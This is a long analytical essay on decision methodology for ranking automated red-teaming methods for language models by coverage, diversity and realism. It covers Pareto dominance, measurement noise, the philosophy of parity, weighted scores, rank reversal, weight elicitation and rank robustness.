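Adding success rate to the list of criteria puts D on the front, because D succeeds 56.2% of the time and E 54.9%. That lead is small, and success rate nearly duplicates coverage, on which the two are level. Adding the computing spent before the test would change more. A and B need no tuning, so C would no longer dominate either of them. Someone who wants to defend a losing method can usually think of a criterion on which it wins, which is a good reason to fix the list before anyone sees the scores.

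Adding a criterion can end any existing dominance, but it can create dominance only between methods that tied on every other criterion. Such ties are common when small differences count as ties. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 language models by the speed, energy use and peak memory of the code they write, and treated statistically insignificant differences as ties. On one of its two problem sets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra dominated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only because its code had lower peak memory. Removing the memory criterion would enlarge the front by adding Opus 5.5, whereas removing success rate from the list for A to H shrinks the front.

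Long lists leave dominance with little to order. Suppose that two methods have random scores on k independent criteria, with no ties. X is ahead on each criterion with probability 1/2, so:

P(X dominates Y) = 2⁻ᵏ

Y is equally likely to dominate X, so with k criteria the chance that either dominates the other is 2 × 2⁻ᵏ. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) derives this figure. The chance is one in two with two criteria, one in four with three, and one in 512 with ten. Dominance is more likely when criteria rise and fall together and less likely when they conflict. If the three criteria were independent, one variant would be expected to dominate the other in about seven of the 28 pairs, but the table has only three such pairs. The lower count is consistent with the conflict between the goals, although eight related variants are too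 few to measure that conflict.

### Noise and tolerance

Dominance depends only on which method scores higher on each criterion, so a tiny measurement error can decide it. If two methods are equally good on three criteria and independent errors separate their scores, one will appear to dominate the other a quarter of the time. Noise can also hide real dominance. If X is slightly better than Y on all three criteria and each comparison independently comes out right 80% of the time, X will appear to dominate Y in only 51% of tests (0.8³).

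Noise also makes the Pareto front as a whole look better than it is, since a method may be on it only because of a lucky measurement. *KNN-Averaging for Noisy Multi-objective Optimisation*, a 2021 paper on search algorithms, shows this in a simulation. The measured front looked much better than the true one, and after repeated measurements, some of its members turned out to dominate others.

Of the methods A to H in the table, G has the weakest case for being on the front. H matches G on coverage and beats it on realism, so G is on the front only because it has 173.6 topics to H's 169.2. The topic counts depend on how similar two tests must be for the clustering algorithm to group them. Hu and colleagues varied that setting for D and F, and F had more topics than D at every setting they tried. They don't report doing this for G and H, whose topic counts are much closer.

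One remedy is to collect more data on the methods whose place on the front is still uncertain. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) describes an algorithm that collects human judgments between pairs of language models, one criterion at a time. It stops testing a model once there is enough evidence to tell whether that model is on the front, and continues until it can report the whole front at a chosen level of confidence. A red team could similarly rerun G and H, or D and E, before testing A any further.

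Shan and colleagues also use a stricter definition of dominance, which requires a method to be ahead on every criterion. E would then not dominate D, because they tie on coverage. They argue that someone who cares only about the tied criterion has no performance-based reason to discard either method. That is fair for a true tie, but D and E may tie only because coverage is measured so coarsely.

The other remedy is a tolerance, a margin within which two scores count as equal. Rua and colleagues use statistical significance, so that one model dominates another if it is significantly better on at least one measure and significantly worse on none. The table of A to H has no error bars, so any tolerance for it is a guess. With margins of ten topics and 0.010 in realism, H dominates G and the front shrinks to C, E, F and H. If a difference of one harm category also counts as a tie, one method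 dominates the other in nine pairs, and only C, F and H remain on the front.

Under exact dominance, if one method dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first also dominates the third. This can fail when tolerances are used, because small differences ignored in each comparison can add up. Under the wider margins, H dominates G and G dominates D, but H does not dominate D. H has about four fewer topics than G, and G has about eight fewer than D. Both gaps are within the margin, but the gap of nearly thirteen between H and D is outside it.

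With a tolerance, dominance can even run in a circle. Take a margin of 1 on each of three criteria:

| Method | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Z | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

X leads Y by 1.5 on the first criterion and trails by only 0.8 and 0.7 on the others, so X dominates Y. In the same way, Y dominates Z and Z dominates X. Every method is dominated, so the front is empty. Rua and colleagues write that a dominated model is inferior under any weighting. That is true of exact dominance but not of this version, because weighting the second criterion heavily puts Y above X.

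A tolerance based on significance also makes methods with little data harder to rule out. In the same study, GLM 5.3 Flash solved only 22 of 70 tasks on one problem set and still reached the front, because 22 results were too few to distinguish it from GPT-6 Astra. A red-teaming method with three successes would benefit in the same way, so a report that uses such a rule should name the methods that are on the front for lack of evidence.

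### "Pareto optimal" as a claim

Hu and colleagues subtitle their paper *A Path to Pareto Optimal Red Teaming* and conclude that their system "achieves Pareto optimality" across coverage, diversity and realism. Allmendinger and colleagues define a solution as Pareto optimal if no feasible solution dominates it, but a table can show only that no method in the table dominates it. Hu and colleagues compared their system with rival methods mainly on success rate, so some rival might dominate C. One of their tuned variants, D, is dominated by another member of its own pool.

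The result may also hold only for Llama 3.1 8B, the one target in the table. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, used dominance to compare three algorithms for training neural networks on final performance and speed, separately for each of eight test problems. The order varied with the problem. When the problem was training a text model on *War and Peace*, the plainest algorithm beat two enhanced versions of itself.

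Even within a pool, a place on the front is a weak distinction. The expected size of the front for n methods with random, independent scores on k criteria, written S(n, k), follows from a short argument. Sort the methods by one criterion. Only the methods above the i-th can dominate it, so it is on the front if none of them beats it on all the remaining k − 1 criteria. The chance of that is S(i, k − 1) ÷ i, and adding up the chances gives:

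S(n, k) = Σ S(i, k − 1) ÷ i, for i from 1 to n, with S(n, 1) = 1

For eight methods, the formula gives 4.5 on the front with three criteria and 5.8 with four. The table has five and six, about as many as we would expect from random numbers. The share on the front grows quickly with the number of criteria. In simulated problems with 1,024 possible solutions each, Allmendinger and colleagues found under 5% of solutions on the front with two criteria, about half with seven and more than 99% with twenty.

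A method also reaches the front if it has the highest score on any one criterion, however bad its other scores are. For example, no method in the table would dominate one that covers a single harm category, finds one topic there and scores 0.60 on realism, because H, the most realistic of the eight, scores 0.553.

"C dominates A" is more informative than "C is Pareto optimal" because it names the comparison and could easily have been false. Hu and colleagues tested three other untuned variants, and C dominates those too. Tuning therefore improved all three measures on this target, although C also benefited from extra compute for training.

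### Are undominated methods equally good?

The imaginary method with one topic is on the front alongside C, but few people would call them equally good. One method may be plainly better overall even when neither dominates the other, and checking for dominance won't reveal this.

Even in closer cases, two methods aren't tied just because neither dominates the other. Neither D nor F dominates the other, and the same is true of E and F. If both pairs were therefore tied, D and E would also be tied, but E dominates D.

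The same pattern underlies a well-known argument in philosophy, which Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls the small-improvement argument. Applied to these methods, it runs:

1. D is neither better nor worse than F.
2. E is better than D.
3. E is not better than F.
4. Therefore D is not better than F, worse than F or equally good.

If "better" means "dominates", all three premises are true of the table. The philosophical question is whether they can also all be true if "better" means "better all things considered". Someone with a definite exchange rate between categories and topics will reject the first premise or the third. In Joseph Raz's 1986 example, a person can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better, even if the legal one is slightly improved. The premises are plausible here because most people have no exchange rate between the two careers.

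Chang describes cases in which hesitation between two options is hard to explain by ignorance alone. In one, someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither better, and a slightly more fragrant tea would still not be better than the coffee. There seems to be no hidden fact about which tastes better to that person. In another, a hiring committee studies two philosophers' writings exhaustively and concludes that neither shows more talent.

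These replies are weaker when applied to red-teaming. No evaluator can judge D and F with the authority a drinker has over the taste of tea. Chang's committee also agrees to judge only work already done, because future merit is hard to predict, but a developer usually cares about failures after release, which nobody has measured. Hesitation between D and F is therefore weak evidence that no exchange rate exists.

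John Broome accepts that such comparisons are hard, but thinks this is because "better" is vague. Suppose D gained topics one at a time. With few enough topics it would be clearly worse than F, and with enough it would be clearly better, since it covers an extra category. Neither verdict seems right for a range in between. Chang thinks that somewhere in that range, it is false that D is better, false that F is better, and false that they are equal. Broome thinks these claims are neither true nor false, just as it is neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

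Broome's main argument rests on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better than Y. Suppose there were a middle range where it is false that either method is better, and its upper edge were blurred. At that edge, it would be false that F is better than D but not false that D is better than F. By the principle, D would then be better, so the edge would be sharp. Since "better" clearly has blurred edges, Broome concludes that the middle range cannot exist and that the whole zone is vague.

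Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* argues that the principle yields a contradiction if anything is a borderline case of anything, so it is either false or has nothing to apply to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists several other counterexamples and some attempts at defence. Broome's conclusion can hold without the principle, because vagueness certainly exists and may explain the hard cases without any new kind of relation.

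Chang proposes such a relation, called parity, in which two things are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She starts with Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to one who is obviously less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. If one small step can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo. Critics doubt that premise because many steps that look harmless can add up to a large change, as they do under a tolerance.

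If "better" is vague, a team that has to publish a ranking may make the word precise by choosing a reasonable exchange rate between coverage, diversity and realism, as long as it admits that another reasonable rate could reverse the order. If the methods are on a par or incomparable, no exchange rate makes a single score correct.

### A best method, or one that nothing beats

A team can choose a method without settling that dispute. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones. An optimal option is at least as good as every other, while a maximal option is one that no other option beats. Judged by dominance on the three criteria, C, E, F, G and H are all maximal and no method is optimal. Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot rank them and holds out for an optimal choice, even though both are maximal. Sen argues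 that reasoning can properly end with a maximal choice.

But a series of such choices can leave a team with a worse method than it started with. Suppose a team uses E. It considers F, finds that neither dominates the other, and switches. Next year it considers D, finds that neither D nor F dominates the other, and switches again. Each switch was permissible, but D covers no more categories than E, finds fewer topics and is less realistic. On the general problem, Broome says that a person who makes such a series of choices is not irrational so long as they disown the earlier choice. A red team can protect itself more simply by comparing the new method, before each switch, with every method still available to it, including the ones it has given up.

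## What does a weight in a combined score mean, and where can it come from?

Dominance leaves C, E, F, G and H unordered. A weighted score puts every pair in order by turning each method's results into one number. The usual recipe begins with min-max scaling, which gives 0 to the worst method in the pool on each criterion and 1 to the best:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − worstᵢ) ÷ (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the method's result on criterion i. The recipe then multiplies each rescaled score by a weight and adds up the products:

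Score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

The weights normally sum to 1. Suppose a team gives coverage a weight of 0.4, and diversity and realism 0.3 each. In the pool of eight, C's rescaled scores are 0.837 for coverage, 0.857 for diversity and 0.608 for realism, so its total is 0.774.

It is tempting to read the 0.4 as a statement that coverage makes up 40% of what matters. But the number has no meaning until we know the scale it multiplies. Coverage runs from 50.0% to 92.9% in this pool, a range of 42.9 points, so each extra point adds 0.4 ÷ 42.9 = 0.0093 to a method's score. Diversity has a range of 177.2 topics, so each extra topic adds 0.3 ÷ 177.2 = 0.0017. One point of coverage is therefore worth 5.5 topics. In general:

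Value of one unit of criterion i, in units of criterion j = (wᵢ ÷ rangeᵢ) ÷ (wⱼ ÷ rangeⱼ)

This is the exchange rate that a team needed in order to choose between D and F.

Min-max scaling gives every additional topic the same value, so the step from 170 topics to 180 counts as much as the step from 330 to 340. A team that sees diminishing returns can replace this straight line with a curve, known as a value function. To draw the curve, the team can choose a halfway point m, where going from 169 topics to m is worth as much as going from m to 346. Under min-max scaling, m would be 258. If the team chooses 230 and draws straight lines between the three points, E's diversity score rises from 0.26 to 0.39 with the same 216 topics.

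### Two losers leave and the winner changes

Under these weights, C ranks first and E fifth. A and B, which C dominates, rank last, so an analyst might delete them and recalculate.

| Method | Score in the full pool | Rank | Score without A and B | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.774 | 1 | 0.439 | 2 |
| F | 0.642 | 2 | 0.308 | 4 |
| H | 0.635 | 3 | 0.300 | 5 |
| G | 0.560 | 4 | 0.225 | 6 |
| E | 0.499 | 5 | 0.499 | 1 |
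| D | 0.422 | 6 | 0.422 | 3 |
| A | 0.284 | 7 | – | – |
| B | 0.196 | 8 | – | – |

E goes from fifth place to first, though the weights and the results for E and C are unchanged. This is called a rank reversal, and it happens here because removing A and B, which had the lowest coverage, changes the coverage scale. The lowest coverage in the pool is now 85.9%, and the range shrinks from 42.9 points to 7.0. C, F, G and H all cover 85.9%, so their rescaled coverage falls from 0.837 to 0 and each of them loses 0.335 from its total. D and E stay at 1, so their totals don't change.

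The exchange rate between coverage and diversity has changed with the range. One point of coverage was worth 5.5 topics and is now worth 33.8. A whole harm category, which is seven points in the table, was worth 39 topics and is now worth 236, more than the entire gap in diversity between the best method and the worst. F's lead of 164 topics over D lies between those two values, so F beats D at the old rate and loses to it at the new one.

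An interested party could exploit this. Adding any method that covers eleven categories or fewer would put C back on top, as long as it didn't change the other two ranges. A researcher promoting C could therefore add a weak baseline to the comparison, and a researcher promoting E could leave the baselines out. Either could defend the choice as good practice. Some voting rules have the same weakness. Bouyssou, Marchant and Perny, in *Social Choice Theory and Multicriteria Decision Aiding*, consider it worse in decision analysis than in elections, because the set of options is seldom given in advance. This applies to red-teaming, where the pool of methods changes with every new paper.

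### The quarrel over the Analytic Hierarchy Process

Decision analysts have argued about rank reversal since at least 1983, when Belton and Gear published a short paper on what they called a shortcoming of Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). People using AHP compare two things at a time, judging how much more important one criterion is than another and how much better one option is than another on each criterion. For each criterion, the standard version turns the judgments about options into shares that add up to 1 across the pool. An option's score is the weighted sum of its shares.

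When methods are scored by their share of the total on each criterion, adding a copy of one method can reverse the order of two others. For example, method X covers 90% of categories and finds 100 topics, while method Y covers 30% and finds 250. Both criteria have a weight of 0.5. X has 90/120 of the coverage and 100/350 of the topics, so it scores 0.518 and Y scores 0.482. If somebody adds an exact copy of X under another name, X's shares fall to 90/210 and 100/450. X then scores 0.325, and Y leads with 0.349.

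The cause is again a change in how many topics a point of coverage is worth. X leads by 60 points of coverage and Y by 150 topics, so the two tie when a point is worth 2.5 topics. Under AHP, a point was worth 2.9 topics before the copy appeared, which put X ahead, and 2.1 afterwards, which put Y ahead.

Saaty replied that such reversals can be legitimate, because an option may lose value when similar options appear, as a rare object does when it becomes common. This is sometimes true of red teaming. A team that already runs X gains nothing from its copy and should prefer to add Y. But that team is choosing a set of methods, and scores for single methods are a poor guide to that choice. If a team will run only one method, the presence of X's copy in the comparison is no reason to switch from X to Y.

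*Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 UK government manual, agrees with AHP's critics. It says that users find the method's paired comparisons straightforward, but reports "serious doubts" about its theoretical foundations and notes that many specialists regard rank reversal as inconsistent with rational evaluation. The manual recommends a plain weighted sum instead. But as A and B have shown, a plain weighted sum also allows rank reversal if the scales depend on the pool and the weights do not.

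### Fixing the ends of the scale

Choosing the two ends of each scale without looking at the pool solves this problem. Decision analysts call this global scaling, as opposed to local scaling, where the best and worst options in the pool set the ends.

Coverage naturally runs from 0% to 100%. Realism has a natural bottom at 0 and a reasonable top at 1, the level of real prompts, though bland tests can exceed it. The top for diversity is harder to set. Hu and colleagues counted topics in samples of 1,000 tests, so no method could score above 1,000, but none comes near it. A more useful top might be the number of topics in 1,000 real harmful prompts, counted with the same clustering settings.

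With fixed scales of 0 to 100% for coverage, 0 to 1,000 topics for diversity and 0 to 1 for realism, the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 rank the methods C, F, E, H, D, G, A, B. Removing A and B, or any other method, leaves the rest in the same order. But if the team sets the top of the diversity scale at 400 topics instead of 1,000, a coverage point is worth 5.3 topics instead of 13.3, and D moves above H. With fixed scales, this exchange rate no longer depends on which methods are in the pool, but it does depend on the ends someone picks for each scale. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* makes the general point that, with the weights held constant, the final ranking depends on the choice of scoring scales.

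People may also disagree about where the ends of the scale belong. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, asked 42 graduate students and staff at an American university to name a very poor price and an excellent price for an ordinary family car. The "very poor" prices ran from $22,000 to $60,000 and the "excellent" ones from $10,000 to $22,000, so one person considered $22,000 very poor and another considered it excellent. A red team would need to settle such differences and publish the ends before it sees any results. It would also have to let later methods score below 0 or above 1, because stretching the scale to fit them would bring back the old problem.

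According to the 2009 manual, the choice between local and global scaling should not change the ranking. That is right if the weights are adjusted to match the scales. The ranking reversed here because coverage's weight stayed at 0.4 after A and B were removed, although the coverage range had shrunk to about a sixth of its original size. Reducing the weight in the same proportion, then rescaling all three weights to sum to 1, gives 0.098 for coverage and 0.451 for each of the others. This restores the old order: C, F, H, G, E, D.

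### Asking for weights

If weights depend on ranges, the people who supply them have to think about ranges. The question "How important is coverage?" can't be answered properly because it doesn't specify a range. Someone might say with equal conviction that coverage matters most whether the methods differ by six harm categories or by one, even though those two cases call for very different weights.

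The standard remedy is swing weighting, which the UK government sets out for its analysts in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024). The guide forbids deriving weights from importance alone and gives the example of buying a family car. A buyer may care most about safety, but if all the cars on the shortlist are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to separate them.

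For the eight methods, swing weighting would go like this:

1. Imagine a method with the worst result in the pool on everything: 50.0% coverage, 169 topics and a realism of 0.433.
2. Ask the team which criterion it would raise first, if it could raise only one of them to the best level in the pool. Suppose it picks coverage, which would go from seven categories to thirteen. That swing gets 100 points.
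3. Ask how much the swing from 169 topics to 346 is worth compared with the coverage swing. Suppose the team says three quarters, or 75 points.
4. Ask the same about the swing in realism from 0.433 to 0.553. Suppose the answer is again 75.
5. Divide each figure by the total of 250. The weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

The team could have chosen the original weights sensibly, but it would have been judging a coverage swing of six harm categories. Without A and B, that swing is a single category, so if the team values all categories equally, it should now give the swing about 16 points instead of 100.

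In the guide, a facilitator runs this as a workshop, where participants try to resolve their differences and record any that remain. They then check whether the final order makes sense to them and rerun the scoring with other weights. But the government lets analysts use weighted scores only to cut a long list of options to a short one. Analysts must then compare the short-listed options by their costs and benefits or by cost-effectiveness.

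In a more demanding procedure, the team sets the exchange rate directly. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described it in their 1976 book on decisions with several objectives. The analyst shows the team two imaginary methods. One has the best diversity in the pool and the worst coverage. The other starts with the worst of both, and the analyst gradually raises its coverage until the team finds the two methods equally good. At that point, the gain in coverage is worth as much to the team as the full range of diversity, from worst to best. If the team reaches that point three quarters of the way up the coverage scale, diversity's weight is three quarters of coverage's. The questions are harder, but the answers leave less room for misunderstanding because each one is a trade between coverage and diversity.

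### When adding scores is legitimate

Even with good weights, a weighted sum is valid only if the criteria combine additively. Keeney and Raiffa's main condition for this is preferential independence. If two methods have the same realism and differ only in coverage and diversity, which one is better must not depend on that shared level of realism. The same must hold for every other way of dividing the criteria into those on which the methods match and those on which they differ. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, list a further condition, difference independence, which requires the gap in value between two levels of one criterion to stay the same whatever the levels of the others.

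The 2009 manual gives the example of a trifle. How much someone enjoys it depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so no weighted sum of the three amounts will rank trifles correctly. To check for this problem, the manual suggests asking whether you can score the options on one criterion without knowing their scores on the others.

Diversity could well fail that test. On the scales of the full pool, 100 extra topics add 0.17 to a method's score whether its tests read like real prompts or gibberish. A developer who wants a chatbot to behave well with ordinary users may care a lot about 100 extra topics of natural requests but hardly at all about 100 of gibberish, so the value of diversity depends on realism for that developer. A security team might disagree and find the sum acceptable, since real attackers do send gibberish.

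The failure probably matters little for A to H, because their realism scores all lie between 0.433 and 0.553, and the value of a topic is unlikely to change much within that range. It would matter in a pool that also included a method like GCG, which computes its strings. The manual offers two simple repairs. One is to reject any method whose realism falls below some level and add up scores only for the rest. The other is to merge the two criteria, for example by counting only topics that appear in sufficiently realistic tests. Multiplying the scores is a third possibility, but it has complications that come up under Arrow's theorem.

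#### Counting the same thing twice

Coverage and diversity also overlap. Hu and colleagues define diversity as the number of topics averaged over all 14 categories, so a category in which a method finds nothing contributes a zero. Suppose F lost every success in one category that had an average number of topics. Its coverage would fall by 7.1 points, which would lower its score by 0.067 on the scales of the full pool. Its diversity would fall by about 25 topics, which would lower its score by another 0.042. Losing one category therefore reduces the score twice, and the second reduction is more than 60% as large as the first.

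Coverage and diversity overlap only partly. A category with a success rate between 5% and 10% counts as uncovered but still yields a full sample of 1,000 successful tests, so it need not lower the topic count. Across the eight methods, the correlation between coverage and diversity is only about 0.1.

Correlation is a poor test of double counting, since two criteria can rise together and still matter separately. The manual suggests a better test, using the example of a drug company that scores new compounds on commercial value and medical need. If two compounds have the same expected profit and the same results on everything else, but the company prefers the one that meets a greater medical need, then medical need has some value beyond profit and deserves its own criterion. A red team can apply the same test to two methods that have equal coverage and realism, and whose output would prevent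 equally many failures after release, but one of which found more topics. If nobody prefers that method, diversity matters only as a means of preventing failures and needs no weight of its own.

### How well people state weights

In experiments, people have mostly adjusted their weights too little when the range changed. In a 1976 experiment by Levin, Kim and Corry, college students assessed other students' performance from midterm and final exam grades. The experimenters varied the range of the grades, but the students' weights did not change. Beattie and Baron found no sensitivity to range in five of six experiments in 1991. The exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, so people had no earlier experience to rely on.

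In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber measure the shortfall with an index. It is 1 when people adjust a weight exactly as much as the change in range requires, and 0 when they don't adjust it at all. Monat reports in a review of this work that their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

The way the question is asked makes a large difference. Fischer compared three ways of asking in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, and Monat gives the index values as 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs. A team asked only about importance would therefore probably keep the weight on coverage near 0.4 after A and B had left, which is the mistake that put E first.

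Monat argues that even 0.62 can be too low. In an invented example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Local scaling stretches that $200 difference over the whole price scale. If the buyer then corrects the weights only as far as an index of 0.62, the cheapest car wins by 5.07 to 4.94, although it is the worst or joint worst on fuel economy, performance and style. Monat recommends combining global scales with plain importance ratings. In the experiment with 42 people, six got an ordering that Monat considered wrong when they used swing weights on local scales, and nobody did with global scales.

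Monat chose cases where local scales were likely to do badly, and judged the answers against expectations about which car was better, so the experiment doesn't show that global scales do better in general. Importance ratings are still vague on a global scale. Somebody who gives price a weight of 0.7 when the scale bottoms out at $60,000 has accepted a different exchange rate from somebody who gives it 0.7 when the scale bottoms out at $22,000. Fixing the ends of the scale and making the trades explicit would deal with both problems.

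#### More detail, more weight

Weights also depend on how finely the list divides each goal. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people three objectives to weight and described them with three, four, five or six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to the objectives that were described in more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting techniques, but it was somewhat weaker with those that derived weights from judgments of whole options.

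The bias probably arises because people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* builds this explanation into a model for correcting the bias. With three criteria, each starts at a third. If someone splits one criterion in two and people start again from equal weights, each of the four criteria starts at a quarter, so the two new ones together start with half the total weight.

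Adding a criterion that overlaps with another can change a ranking a lot. With A and B removed, C ranks first of the remaining six methods, scoring 0.488 when coverage, diversity and realism are min-max scaled and weighted equally. Suppose success rate is added as a fourth criterion and each criterion gets a quarter of the weight. Success rate and coverage largely overlap, and together they now have half the weight, so finding many successes counts for more even if nobody decided it should. C, which has the lowest success rate of the six, drops to fourth with 0.366, behind E, D and F.

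The evidence for the bias in individuals is less consistent. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that averages over large groups don't describe how any one person behaves, and tend towards equal weights anyway. An experiment in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001) found that dividing a criterion could lower its weight as well as raise it. A red team can't safely correct for a bias when it doesn't know the direction, but it can ask for the weights twice, with the criteria grouped differently, and see whether they change.

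#### Different questions, different exchange rates

Explicit trades track ranges better than the other techniques, but they have their own bias. Sun and colleagues asked 336 people in six European countries to compare apartments by monthly rent (€600 to €1,500), distance to work (5 to 15 kilometres) and distance to the shops (100 to 500 metres). Each person made the trades twice, once adjusting the criterion they cared about most and once using the one they cared about least as the yardstick.

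| Yardstick | Most important criterion | Middle criterion | Least important criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most important criterion | 0.592 | 0.272 | 0.135 |
| The least important criterion | 0.553 | 0.331 | 0.116 |

The same people with the same preferences should have given the same weights under both procedures. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which people start at the worst level of whatever they are adjusting and stop too soon. Even the small differences between the averages change the trade-off. For someone who cares most about rent and next about the commute, and whose value for each changes linearly, the weights in the first row make a kilometre of commuting equivalent to about €41 a month, and those in the second make it about €54. Some individuals were far less consistent, including one whose middle weight differed by 0.66 between the two procedures.

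Using both yardsticks and fitting one set of weights to all the answers gave intermediate values for the two more important criteria. This is a sensible compromise, though there are no true weights to compare it with. The questions were also hard, and the researchers had to drop 68 of the 404 people who finished because their answers fell outside the permitted range or repeated the same value throughout. Weights for red-teaming methods are likely to be even less reliable, because few people have a sense of what a topic or a hundredth of a realism point is worth, whereas apartment hunters know what rent and commuting feel like.

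### The case for using weights anyway

The best argument for weights is that choosing a method without them still means trading one measure against another. A team that picks F over D gives up a harm category for extra topics, even if nobody says so. A committee that goes by its overall impression of the table makes the same trade, and the 2009 manual warns that people who read a table this way often add up the columns as though they all counted equally. A written weight lets an outsider see the trade and object to it.

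The manual describes a case in which this mattered. In the United States, analysts used multi-criteria methods to rank five possible sites for nuclear waste. The Department of Energy then chose the sites ranked first, third and fifth for further study. Keeney checked whether those three might still make the best combination, and found that the fifth site didn't belong in it. Opponents filed 46 lawsuits, and a congressional investigation supported the analysis and found the department's decision process flawed. Without a published ranking, the choice of the fifth site would have been much harder to challenge.

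But a weight is also more precise than the choice it is meant to reflect, because it sets a single rate of exchange between criteria where the choice only implies a range. Suppose a team picks C over both F and H. All three have the same coverage, so the choice depends only on diversity and realism. C has 25 fewer topics than F and is 0.070 more realistic, so the team must value 0.01 of realism at 3.6 topics or more. C has 152 more topics than H and is 0.047 less realistic, so the team must value 0.01 of realism at no more than 32 topics. Any rate between 3.6 and 32 fits the choice. Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the full pool set the rate at 14.8, which is more precise than the team's choice can support.

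## How much do weighted rankings change when the weights change?

A team that chooses weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 can rarely explain why it didn't choose 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. This doesn't matter if both sets produce the same ranking. Researchers have studied how often that happens for composite indices, which combine several indicators into a single score, usually to rank countries or universities. The best known is the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), which from 1994 to 2009 was the equally weighted average of a country's rescaled results for health, education and income.

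### Agreement under every weighting

The strictest test is whether one option never scores below another under any non-negative weights. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, call such a comparison fully robust. They prove that if X outscores Y at the starting weights, the comparison is fully robust exactly when X is at least as good as Y on every criterion.

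To prove this, first suppose X scores at least as high as Y on every criterion. Each of X's weighted scores is then at least as high as Y's, so X's total is too, whatever the weights. Now suppose instead that no weighting puts Y ahead. If all the weight is on coverage, the total equals the coverage score, so X must score at least as high as Y on coverage. The same argument works for each of the other criteria.

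One method therefore ranks above another under every weighting exactly when it dominates the other, which is true for three of the 28 pairs in the table of A to H. The order of each of the other 25 pairs depends on the weights, so anyone who wants to order more than three pairs has to rule out some weightings.

### How far the weights can move

For the pairs that can be reversed, Foster and colleagues measure how much the weights have to change first. If X outscores Y at the starting weights, then:

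r* = D₀ ÷ (D₀ + Dₘ)

D₀ is X's lead over Y at the starting weights. Dₘ is the largest lead Y could have under any weighting. Y's lead is largest when all the weight goes to the criterion on which Y beats X by most, so Dₘ is the gap on that criterion. If Y is not ahead on any criterion, Dₘ is 0 and r* is 1. If X's lead is tiny and Y is far ahead on at least one criterion, r* is close to 0.

Two pairs of countries with the same gap in the 2004 HDI can differ greatly in r*. Australia led Sweden and Ireland led Canada, both by 0.006. Australia was ahead of Sweden on health, education and income, so r* is 1. But Canada was ahead of Ireland by 0.037 on health, so r* is 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.037), or 0.14. Moving 0.05 of weight to health from each of the other two components would put Canada ahead.

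The measure also has a geometric meaning. With three criteria, all possible weightings form a triangle whose corners each put all the weight on one criterion. If this triangle is shrunk towards the starting weights just until no weighting inside it reverses the pair, r* is the length of its sides as a fraction of the original. For example, if the starting weights are equal and the sides are a quarter of their original length, each corner gives one criterion a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. A pair with an r* of at least 0.25 keeps its order everywhere in that smaller triangle.

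#### C against E

With all eight methods in the pool and equal weights, C scores 0.767 and E scores 0.444, so D₀ is 0.323. E beats C only on coverage, by 0.163 after rescaling, so r* is 0.323 ÷ 0.487, or about 0.66. If the weights on diversity and realism stay equal to each other, E overtakes C only when coverage's weight passes 0.78.

Removing A and B stretches the coverage scale. C then scores 0.488, while E still scores 0.444. C's lead shrinks to 0.044, and the gap between them on coverage grows to 1. As a result, r* drops to 0.04, and E overtakes C when coverage's weight passes 0.36, just above one third.

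The two results are consistent because both reflect the same trade-off between C and E. C has 105 more topics than E, and its lead in realism is worth another 96 topics when the full ranges of diversity and realism count equally. Together, these leads equal 201 topics, while E leads by one harm category, or seven points of coverage. In both pools, E ranks above C if a coverage point is worth more than about 29 topics. With equal weights, a coverage point is worth 4.1 topics in the full pool and 25.3 without A and B, so the smaller pool is close to the threshold where the order changes.

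The effect extends to many other pairs. Of the 15 pairs among C to H, 13 have an r* of at least 0.25 at equal weights when A and B are in the pool, but only five do when A and B are excluded. Whether a researcher can truthfully report that most of the ranking survives moderate changes in the weights therefore depends on whether these two weak baselines are included.

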